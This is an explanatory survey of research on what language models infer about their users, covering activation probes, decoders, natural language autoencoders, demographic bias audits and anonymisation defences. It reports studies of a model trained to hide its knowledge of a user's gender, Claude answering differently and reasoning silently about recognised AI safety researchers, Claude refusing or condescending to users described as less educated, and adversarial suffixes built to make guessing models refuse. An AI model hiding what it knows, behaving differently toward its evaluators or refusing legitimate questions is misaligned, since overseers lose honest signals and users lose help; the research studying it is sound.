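A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, which are usually facts about the users. A probe trained this way can show how much a conversation reveals about a user, but it is a poor guide to what the model has assumed, because the model may be wrong.

Suppose a chatbot assumes the right gender for 60 of 100 users and the wrong one for the other 40. A probe that always identified users' true gender would score 100%, but it would misreport the chatbot's assumption for 40 people. This can happen because the activations contain many cues, and the probe can weigh them differently from the model. If the chatbot treats everyone who asks about Linux as a man, the probe may still identify the women among them from other things they wrote. Those women would see a correct profile on their screens but get advice meant for men.

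Asking a model whom it thinks it is talking to may not reveal what it assumes about the user. The model may decline to guess someone's gender or race, and the question may prompt a guess that it wouldn't otherwise have made. A model can also act on an assumption that it hardly ever states when asked, as Llama's story about Korean street food showed.

### Beliefs revealed by later answers

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the lab Transluce use a less direct method in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They continue the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute. If the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has assumed the user lives in Japan. They call this assumption the model's revealed belief.

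To measure it, they collect several answers and have GPT-4.1-mini judge which value of the attribute each answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. They shuffle the options and average the judge's probabilities. This method doesn't require asking the model what it believes, and it measures something that affects users, the answers they get.

The follow-up question can distort the result, though. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Llama also tends to place people in the United States. In their synthetic data, they therefore counted a belief only if the model gave it a higher probability than it did when asked the same question with no information about the user.

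Real conversations were harder. For the PRISM chats, the team found only two requests that weren't heavily biased, one for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for a made-up obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

### A decoder that answers questions about activations

The team then trained a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The decoder started as a copy of the model under study. They gave it a row of question marks as placeholders, replaced the activations at those positions with activations from the conversation, and added a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They trained it to give the answer that matched the revealed belief.

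Each synthetic training example paired a hidden instruction that revealed a fact about the user ("The user is a mother of 2 children") with a user question whose answer should depend on that fact. The decoder received activations only from the question, so it couldn't copy the fact from the instruction's activations.

Choi and colleagues kept only the examples in which Llama's answers revealed the intended attribute, which left 78,964 of 399,232 for the 8B model. The decoder therefore learned from the fifth of cases in which Llama's answers most clearly reflected the information it was given. The researchers also kept a PRISM conversation only if the infobox and the obituary gave the same gender for the user.

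On these PRISM conversations, the decoder's answers matched the users' true gender 61% of the time and Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. When the researchers asked Llama directly, its answers matched the true gender 56% of the time. A linear probe trained on the users' true genders predicted Llama's revealed belief less accurately than the decoder did, as one would expect if Llama's assumptions often differ from the facts.

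The 73% score is less impressive if Llama held the same belief about most users. If it treated 70% of these users as men, a program that always answered "man" would score 70%. The decoder began as a copy of Llama and may share its default assumptions, whereas a probe trained on true labels isn't trained to match them. This difference could explain some of the decoder's advantage.

For the 70B model, the researchers could compare answers only with the truth. The decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% when they asked the model an open-ended question and 6% when they asked a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking directly may become less reliable as models become more capable. The 6% is so far below chance that it probably reflects how the model answers questions about gender rather than what it could infer. The decoder's 47% is no better than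 always guessing the most common gender, which would be right for about half of PRISM.

### Whether the decoder reads the model or the text

A decoder can also give a correct answer without reading the model's belief about the user. Activations hold much of the text that produced them, so the decoder might recover the user's words and infer the answer from those. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason such decoders are hard to evaluate.

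Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the problem on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder reading Llama's activations averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text. With another model, Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text alone gave 68%. When the researchers ensured that the decoder had information the model under study lacked, the decoder often used that information to answer.

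This is a particular worry for user attributes. Suppose a user mentions eating kimchi stew every morning. A decoder that recovers the word "kimchi" can answer "South Korea" from its own stereotypes. Because the original model has the same stereotypes, the decoder's answer will probably match the belief the original model reveals in response to a follow-up question, even if the original model hadn't considered nationality until then.

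Changing the activations gives better evidence. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons, individual units in the network, that made Llama more likely to treat a user as French. When they increased these neurons' activity while Llama processed other users' messages, its answers shifted towards France, and the decoder's readings tracked this shift reasonably closely. The messages had not changed, so a decoder that only reconstructed the text would probably have missed it.

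They also adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a chosen answer, then checked whether Llama's behaviour changed to match. This worked fairly well for a decoder connected to every layer. A decoder that received only a middle layer was about as good at reading attributes, but changing its answer had much less effect on Llama. The information it used evidently matched Llama's behaviour but did little to cause that behaviour.

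Later decoders answer much broader questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on more varied tasks, and it could name a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say.

### Compressing the belief into 128 numbers

Belief Self-Distillation, the method of Holmov and colleagues, looks for a small set of numbers that carries the model's beliefs about the user and can also change them. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here the two are copies of the same model, and neither of them changes during training. The method has four steps:

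1. Give the first copy a conversation and multiple-choice questions about the user. Its answer probabilities, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options, are the belief, b.
2. Run the conversation through the first copy without the questions. Take the 4,096 activations at the last position of one layer, h, and multiply them by a matrix A, which leaves 128 numbers: v = A × h.
3. Give the second copy a question but no conversation. Multiply v by another matrix, B, and add the result to the second copy's activations at the same layer.
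4. Compare the second copy's answer probabilities, b′, with b, and adjust A and B to bring them closer.

The second copy never receives the conversation, so whatever it learns about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers. The measure of distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ b × ln(b / b′)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If the first copy gives "man" 70% and "woman" 30%, and the second gives each 50%, the loss is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6), or about 0.08. The loss is zero when both copies give the same probabilities.

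Holmov and colleagues did this for 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI, with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They used about 27,000 real ChatGPT conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They added the adversarial prompts because ordinary users rarely show the attributes most relevant to safety.

### Stated facts and inferred ones look different

The team also tested whether probes trained on users who describe themselves can read what a model infers about users who don't. They took 100 everyday tasks and put a statement about the user in front of each. For example, "I don't have much money" came before a request to explain why people have to file tax returns. They then compared probes trained on these messages with probes trained to predict the model's beliefs about the collected conversations. The scores for Llama are F1, averaged over the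 groups:

| What the probe learned from | Tested on stated facts | Tested on the model's beliefs in collected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with stated facts as labels | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Activations, with the model's beliefs as labels | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| The 128 numbers, with the model's beliefs as labels | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The probe was near-perfect on its own kind of data but close to chance, which is about 0.34, on other kinds. Scores for the other two models fell similarly, from 0.98 to 0.39 and 0.40. A probe can do very well on "I don't have much money" by detecting that kind of statement, which people seldom make when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

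The fairer comparison is between 0.43 and 0.72, because both scores come from material unfamiliar to the probes. Comparing 0.43 with 0.70 is a little unfair, since the belief probes had trained on the same kind of conversation. The belief probes still do much better on unfamiliar material, though 0.72 is a modest score when users have just stated the answer. In the last two rows, cutting 4,096 numbers to 128 lowers the score very little.

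### Changing the belief

To change a belief, the researchers average the 128 numbers over users whom the model takes for men and over those it takes for women, then add the difference to the model's activations through B. They count how often its multiple-choice answers change to the intended group:

| Model | Using the 128 numbers | Using ordinary activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
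| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The method performs best in every comparison, but its lead is much smaller on models other than Llama. The test also favors it, because B was trained specifically to change answers to these multiple-choice questions. A few published examples show effects on ordinary requests too, such as a different main character in a story or a different film recommendation. These are encouraging but don't show how often everyday answers would change.

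When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average. Some of this could come from the model's own associations, such as between being poor and being less educated. Someone who corrected their gender on a dashboard built this way might also change the model's estimate of their income.

Holmov and colleagues also found that the intent a model attributes to its user affects whether it refuses a request.

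### The default user

About 80% of the 128-number vector is the same for every user, and the other 20% distinguishes individuals. The shared part represents a default user, who in all three models is a middle-income European man with no political leaning, a neutral mood and harmless intentions. Confidence is high only for the intentions (98%).

The default depends partly on which conversations were averaged, so it isn't what the models would assume about a person who had typed nothing. It still suggests that much of what a model "believes" about someone is not inferred from that person's words. For Llama, 94% of users came out as university-educated. A user who saw "university" on a dashboard beside their chat might reasonably wonder what they had written to reveal it, even though the label could have appeared regardless of what they wrote.

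### Descriptions that nobody asked for

Both methods need researchers to choose the attributes in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns a single list of activations into a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals:

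error = |original activations − rebuilt activations|²

In the Claude models tested, the descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. They also included user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation, although no one had asked about the user.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, a belief that researchers would hardly have thought to test for. These references began before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Four other transcripts showed the same pattern with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

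The team suspected the training data because these references persisted. They found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in its original language. Claude had apparently learned to look for signs of a hidden native language. A probe for nationality might have detected this, but only if someone had thought to run one on English messages.

The descriptions can't be taken literally, because the verbaliser often invents details. For a text about Korean royal history, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. They reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction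 in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

Researchers can't check an invented belief against the text, as they can an invented chronicle. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description may still be wrong about what those activations do.

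The Russian case is open to this objection. The faulty data would have trained Claude to predict a Russian reply after certain English messages. The activations might have represented the language of the upcoming reply, which the verbaliser described as a fact about the user. Either interpretation would have led Anthropic to the same faulty data, but only one involves a belief about the user.

### What a model can report

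A model's activations may contain more information about a writer than the model can state when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to infer the age group of bloggers and the native language of people who had written essays in English. They gave it either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of its activations while it processed that text. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions.

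This gap shrinks or disappears in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add. Opus had more trouble with bloggers' ages than with native languages, and improving Qwen's autoencoder didn't raise its score for age. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age.

Other models fail to report an attribute because of their training. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew it. They found that information from the model's activations helped an auditor identify the gender, though it helped less when the model simply declined to answer.

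An informal experiment posted on an online forum tested Llama 3.2 3B on synthetic conversations labelled as coming from a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. A probe for age classified the conversations well, but when the model was asked for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child". It also did badly when asked to answer with random code words that stood for the groups, so its errors didn't come only from avoiding age labels. Steering the model towards the correct age improved its answers in both tests.

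The experimenter then switched users partway through a conversation, for example from a child asking about pirate bears to an adult drafting an office memo. If the new user announced the change, the probe's reading switched almost at once. Otherwise it took up to two exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age group. The model may have revised its belief, or the probe may have been responding to the vocabulary of the latest message, which is the word-count objection again. There were only four conversations for each pair of age groups, so the exact timings are not very reliable.

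### What would count as the real user model

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for a reading of the user model. It should match how the language model behaves, and changing it should change that behaviour. They acknowledge that several readings could meet both requirements, and that a "true" internal representation of the user may not be well defined.

Showing that a model has a single picture of its user would take more evidence. The picture should exist before anyone asks a question that depends on it, and it should stay the same when researchers measure it in different ways. Researchers should also be able to change one part of it without changing the rest.

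The evidence for this is mixed. References to Russian appeared throughout Claude's activations long before it replied, so information about a user, or at least about the reply, can persist without a question to prompt it. But the search for a lasting record of each speaker's emotions in Claude found nothing clear, and the 37% spill-over in Llama means that its beliefs aren't cleanly separate. The answers also vary with the wording of the question. When Holmov and colleagues reworded and reordered their multiple-choice questions, 72% to 78% of the answers agreed with the most common one, depending on the model, compared with about 58% for answers picked at random.

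The clearest sign of trouble is that Llama 3.1 8B's assumptions about its users' gender depend on how they are measured. Its default user is a man when it answers multiple-choice questions, but almost all of its users are women in the stories it writes about them. The two groups of researchers used different conversations, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. Llama seems to have one habit for answering questions about people and another for writing fiction about them, and we can't learn much about the user from either.

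A model may not hold a single belief about an attribute such as the user's gender. It may assume one gender when it recommends clothes for a wedding and another when it writes a story. Researchers can measure the assumption for each task by giving the model the same request many times and counting how often it assumes each gender. A dashboard that showed one gender for the whole conversation could match the clothing recommendations but not the story.

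## Behavioural comparisons: whether the answer changes with the user

A probe can show that a model holds information about its user, but the user is affected by the answer. To test whether the answer changes with the user, researchers keep a question fixed, change only what the model can tell about the person asking, and compare the answers. They need many answers from each condition because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The method also works on commercial models because it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

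The idea comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that employers called back more applicants with white-sounding names than Black-sounding ones, although their résumés were otherwise identical.

### What a changed answer shows

Implicit personalization occurs when a model changes its answer because of cues that the user never stated as facts. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What colour is a football?" Someone who spells it "color" is probably American and thinking of a brown ball, while someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white one.

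In their account, the text can affect the answer in two ways. It carries the meaning of the question, and it may also lead the model to infer the user's background. Ideally, researchers would change only the inferred background, but they can't do that with a model they can only question. Jin and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to rewrite questions in another style while keeping the same meaning.

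If the answers then differ, the rewriting caused the difference, but the model may not have inferred anything about the user. The new version may also be longer, harder to read or less formal, and a model can respond to any of these directly. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to find a signal inside the model that tracks the changed answer, then alter that signal.

Jin and colleagues tested seven models, and all of them responded differently to American and British wording. The team also asked the models for essays on exam topics, phrasing the requests in standard American English, in African American English or with a language learner's mistakes. They report that essay quality depended on the phrasing for only one model, Alpaca. By their stated significance threshold, six of the seven should count, but the differences for the other five were much smaller than Alpaca's.

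### The same questions after different conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations instead of rewritten questions. It added fixed questions to the end of the PRISM chats and compared how Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered for different groups of users. A doctor checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking. The salary questions gave the job, location, education and experience.

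| Questions | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Salary to ask for | Lower for non-white users than for white users, and lower for older users. Llama suggested more for women than for men. |
| Whether to seek medical care | Both models sent most non-white groups to a doctor more often than white users, and older users less often. Qwen sent non-binary users less often than men. |
| Legal rights | Llama gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen gave Black users more favourable answers than white users. |
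| Eligibility for benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified. |
| Politically charged facts | Both gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users. |

In some of these areas, more than half of the questions showed statistically significant differences between the answers given to Black and white users, or to women and men, but the differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. On the yes-or-no questions, the average effects of gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, and an effect of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations, a test can detect very slight differences, and about 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance even if there were no real one.

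The medical and legal results probably overstate the effect on a typical question. Kearney and colleagues chose the versions of these questions that each model was least certain about, and an uncertain model is easier to sway. They also didn't remove conversations in which people stated their identity, so some of the differences may come from those statements. The two models often differed in whom they favoured on legal questions, so there is no single direction of bias to correct.

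### Users described as less educated

An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found much larger effects by describing the user outright. It placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One user was Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and another was Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are all now old.

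All three models were less accurate on the misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or poor English. The largest drop was Claude's on the science questions, where it scored 95.6% with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian with the same hobbies and a similar writing style. GPT-4 stayed between 95% and 96% in the same comparison. Llama's score fell from 89% to between 66% and 77% for all four people compared, including a highly educated American. It stayed at 89% to 91% with six other biographies of highly educated people, so something besides education in the four biographies must have lowered it.

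Claude also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell Alexei when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, though it answered the same question for others. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

Some of the replies suggest that Claude may have been playing the villager rather than talking down to him. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model that imitates someone with little schooling will get science questions wrong even if it isn't withholding information. The effect would be just as bad for a real Alexei, but developers would need a different fix. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the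 results.

### One group, several cues

Researchers had treated names, biographies and chat histories as interchangeable ways to tell a model that a user was, say, a Black woman. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues across seven models. Their eight tasks included Kearney's five topics, checking medical claims and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. They looked for differences by gender, race and age in each task, which made 24 comparisons per cue.

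In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They asked about health, salaries and legal rights, and added African American English as a cue. They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant group difference, out of 24 (Weeber and colleagues) | How often GPT-5.2 identified a Black user as Black (Tonneau and colleagues) |
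|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 20 | 99% |
| Name | 1 | 9–36%, depending on the list of names |
| Real chat history | 9 | Under 2% |
| Dialect | – | 10% |

The two columns come from different models and wordings. In the first, the user states the identity and the name appears in the hidden instructions, while in the second, both appear as saved notes about the user. Still, real chats produced a fair number of group differences in one study and almost no correct guesses about race in the other. Many of those differences probably come from something other than a guess about race.

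The choice of conversations may partly explain the differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues used only five chats for each group and didn't control their topics. Since a chat's topic has a large effect on later advice, a few discussions of job hunting could make one group's results look different.

The type of cue can reverse the result. In Kearney's study, models recommended lower salaries when given older people's real conversations. When Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age instead, models recommended up to $5,000 more for older users, perhaps because they associated age with experience. Both studies took their questions from the same collection, but the models differed.

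Tonneau and colleagues found such reversals in eight of nine combinations of model and task for race, and in eight of nine for gender. A researcher who used only one cue would, 32% of the time, have reached a different conclusion about which race the model favoured than the majority of cues indicated. This figure measures how inconsistent the cues are, not how often an audit is wrong, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

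The researchers also measured how each cue changed the answer to each question, then correlated those changes. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users when the same type of cue signalled their race, but 0.66 between users of the same race when the types of cue differed. For example, adding a name to the prompt changed the answers in much the same way whichever race the name suggested.

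OLMo provides the clearest evidence that a cue can change a model's answers without the model stating an inference about the user. It never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model, by 4% to 8%. OLMo may infer the user's race without reporting it when asked, but a simpler explanation is that it responds to the wording itself, since dialect changes the wording of the question and the other cues don't.

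Other results fit better with models acting on their guesses. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it had guessed that the user was Black rather than white, but only $238 higher when the researchers had signalled that the user was Black. Llama showed the same pattern, with differences of $427 and $164. But the same words could have influenced both the guess about race and the salary, so these results don't show that the guess changed the salary.

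These findings narrow what earlier audits can support, though they don't invalidate them. A test that uses names is good evidence about a hiring tool that reads names on résumés, but weak evidence about a chatbot whose users never give their names. The name studies also conflict with each other. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one in which advice disadvantaged women's names and another in which hiring recommendations favoured white women's names. A test that states the user's identity probably overstates the differences in ordinary chats, where people seldom mention their race when asking a medical question. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, since an average could hide two biases in opposite directions.

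### When the model knows exactly who is asking

Some software gives the model the user's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's account email address in the text Claude receives. Zhong and colleagues used this feature to test whether Claude treats particular people differently. They supplied an email address and usually a memory file with the person's name and occupation, so Claude didn't have to infer who the user was from the conversation.

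They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. Claude had four tasks:

- Choose what to do in a dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really do it.
- Estimate its chance of solving a hard exam question.
- Grade an answer from 1 to 10.
- Respond to a request that might be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes.

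Claude's confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI people than for the public on the first task and 1.5 points lower on the second, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. The shifts were smaller for the invented colleagues, but in the same direction. An employer's name therefore has some effect, and a famous person's name adds to it.

A few people had much larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion when they came from Amanda Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models. These individual figures are rough, because each rests on about 100 requests per email address. The drop for Askell was 11 points with her published address but 3.3 with one the researchers had made up. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because AI safety researchers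 were only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest total effects.

The ranking differed for another model, GLM-5.2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came first, an invented employee of a safety organisation second, and Askell 45th. In a separate comparison of 24 models, 22 reported less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. The drop was significant for 16, and no model showed a significant rise.

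The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user in their reasoning in under 3% of the cases where it could be read, though their answers still shifted with the user. The rate was 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, another recent model. Companies sometimes provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, which could leave out some mentions. But when Zhong and colleagues turned Claude's reasoning off, about 80% of the drop in confidence for well-known AI people remained, so most of the effect didn't depend on written reasoning.

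By contrast, when Claude was told that the user's job was to test it for misaligned behaviour, it often mentioned the job in its reasoning, and turning reasoning off removed more than half of the effect. A person's name and a description of their work evidently affect Claude in partly different ways, much as names and stated identities do in the studies of demographic groups.

These changes are mostly harmless so far, but a company that tests a model's safety only with invented users could miss behaviour that appears only with real, recognisable people.

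### When the user would want a different answer

Treating everyone identically would make a chatbot worse. The bus passenger, for example, would probably want an edited complaint to keep some of its original voice. A useful test is whether the user would endorse the difference if they knew what information about them the model had used, how it had changed the answer and what other people got. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar idea, "reflective endorsement", as a guide to how systems use personal information.

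The football answer passes the test easily. A lower salary recommendation for the same job and experience fails, since few people would accept the lower figure after seeing the higher one. Whether different medical advice passes depends on the symptom. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women, and a woman would want a chatbot to take that into account. She would have no reason to want different advice about a symptom that means the same thing in everyone.

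The test works only if the user is properly informed. Jin and colleagues had users say they believed something false, such as that the earth is flat, and then ask about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 was 7 points less accurate with these users than with users who had stated a true belief. Someone might be pleased to hear that vaccines cause autism, but they probably wouldn't endorse that answer after learning that it was false and that the chatbot had given other people the correct one.

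A user's satisfaction with a personalized answer does not reliably show that they endorse the personalization. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants noticed when an AI adapted its arguments to their personal context, but their decisions still moved towards its view. The paper recommends showing people an unpersonalized version alongside the personalized one, which would give them some of the information they need to judge the difference.

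People may also get used to personalization. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot over five days. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot reported taking less of its advice than those without one, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the last session. The chatbots had instructions not to speculate beyond the information they were given, so the trial can't show how people respond to inferences they never agreed to.

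The user's endorsement also can't settle every case. Someone who receives an inflated salary recommendation because of their race might be happy with it, so the test has to include the people who got the lower figure. Someone planning a fraud would not endorse a chatbot's suspicion, even if it were well founded. In that case the chatbot has to consider the possible victims, and the fair comparison is whether it would be equally suspicious of anyone else who made the same request with the same evidence of intent.

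## Experiments in restricting inference

Some people would object to a chatbot's answers depending on who they seem to be, and others would prefer that nobody inferred anything about them at all. Researchers have tried to address these concerns by rewriting the user's text, instructing models to ignore an attribute, altering a model's activations while it runs, and checking its replies before anyone else receives them.

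### Rewriting the text

Ordinary anonymisation software masks names, addresses and other identifiers, but it leaves clues such as the hook turn that pointed to Melbourne. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing such clues. One model infers the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used, another rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues, and the cycle repeats. In tests with 13 language models, this method hid more personal information than commercial anonymisers did and kept the text more useful. In a separate study, 50 people clearly preferred the texts that language models had anonymised.

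Given the bus passenger's message, such a rewriter might delete "lol", spell out "u" and drop the remark about selling off the buses. It might also replace "the 38" with "my bus", because a route number helps show where someone lives.

Yan and colleagues refined the method in *Stop Tracking Me!*, the February 2026 paper that supplied some of the accuracy figures for synthetic comments. Their rewriter also receives the guesser's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words that had the most weight in a small model's calculations just before it guessed. These are the shares of attributes that three models inferred correctly from the synthetic comments in SynthPAI:

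| Guessing model | Original comments | Earlier method, GPT-4o rewriting | New method, GPT-3.5 rewriting | New method, GPT-4o rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 44% | 42% | 35% |

When GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, the two stronger guessers still got about 41% right, compared with 32% for GPT-3.5. The gap almost closed when GPT-4o did the rewriting. A rewriter can only remove clues that it recognises, so it protects less well against a stronger guesser. This is a particular problem for public posts, which stay online while guessers improve, and all three of these models are already old.

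The new method's advantage is also smaller than the table suggests. On another set of synthetic comments, the two methods were within three points of each other when GPT-4o did the rewriting. The new method's texts also scored lower with an automated judge of meaning, readability and invented details, getting 81% and 87% in two tests, compared with 92% and 88% for the earlier method.

Yan and colleagues combined rewriting with a suffix designed to make the guessing model refuse. To create the suffix, a program starts with a hand-written phrase, swaps in random word-pieces, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Together, the two defences cut the accuracy of four open models from 41–57% to below 5%.

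That result overstates the protection. Someone who gets a refusal can still guess at random, which the researchers calculate would succeed 13% to 16% of the time. Their test also assumes that the guesser pastes in the whole text. Anyone who notices an odd string at the end can delete it, and then only the rewriting protects the writer.

The suffix also depends on the model. Finding one requires access to the model's word probabilities, so Yan and colleagues didn't use one against GPT-4o or Gemini. A suffix tuned on three Llama models also worked on two others, but Qwen2.5 7B tended to guess even after refusing. For Qwen, the researchers tuned the suffix to produce a wrong answer instead, which cut accuracy from 58% to 10% without any rewriting.

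Rewriting can also remove details the author needs to include, such as the route number in a complaint about a bus that didn't turn up. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to keep such details. It first identifies what the writer is trying to do, such as share information or express an identity. It then lists the clues to each attribute and sets a limit on how much the text may reveal, on a five-step scale from almost unchanged to fully removed. In the bus complaint, it might keep the route number and delete clues to the writer's politics.

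The researchers compared this with the method of Staab and colleagues on two sets of Reddit-style comments, using the same DeepSeek model to rewrite the text:

| | First set | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing accuracy, original text | 65% | 61% |
| Guessing accuracy, intent-based method | 35% | 41% |
| Guessing accuracy, earlier method | 37% | 33% |
| Meaning preserved, intent-based method | 0.96 | 0.98 |
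| Meaning preserved, earlier method | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The intent-based method preserved more of the meaning in both datasets, but on SynthPAI it also hid less. Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage on a combined usefulness score (0.92 against 0.79 and 0.72), but that score includes word overlap with the original, so methods that change less text score higher. They do not claim that the method offers protection in the worst case.

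Some attributes are much easier to hide than others. On the first set of comments, the intent-based method cut accuracy from 59% to 10% for location and from 57% to 20% for occupation. Accuracy for gender fell only from 89% to 73%, and for income it didn't fall (74% before, 75% after). Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 2 13B, where rewriting cut accuracy from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income. Guesses about location often depend on a few words that a rewriter can replace, while clues to income may be spread across everything a person describes. Gender and income also have few possible answers, so a guesser with no clues would still often be right.

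Both studies involved rewriting forum comments. Rewriting a request to a chatbot also risks a worse answer, since the chatbot can't use the information that was removed.

### Telling the model to ignore it

An instruction such as "ignore the user's demographics" is easy to add and can work in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite several hiring studies in which short instructions against bias were effective. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to be highly selective, race and gender differences of up to 12% appeared in models that had seemed fair.

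In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested the instruction on users who never state who they are. They had GPT-4o write matched dialogues on 50 everyday scenarios. One version of each dialogue contained cues to race, gender or age, such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and another had neutral details in the same places. Every dialogue ended by asking for five film recommendations. GPT-4o then tagged films that it associated with a group, such as *Moonlight* with Black culture. A human annotator agreed with 80% of the 90 tags sampled, but only 63% of those for age.

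In the instruction test, each dialogue contained cues to two attributes. Across 18 comparisons in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, an instruction to ignore demographics lowered the number of tagged films in nine and raised it in the other nine. Most of the increases were tiny. The largest was in Mistral 7B, which recommended about 0.25 more films associated with the user's apparent gender per list of five. One possible reason the instruction failed is that it mentions demographics.

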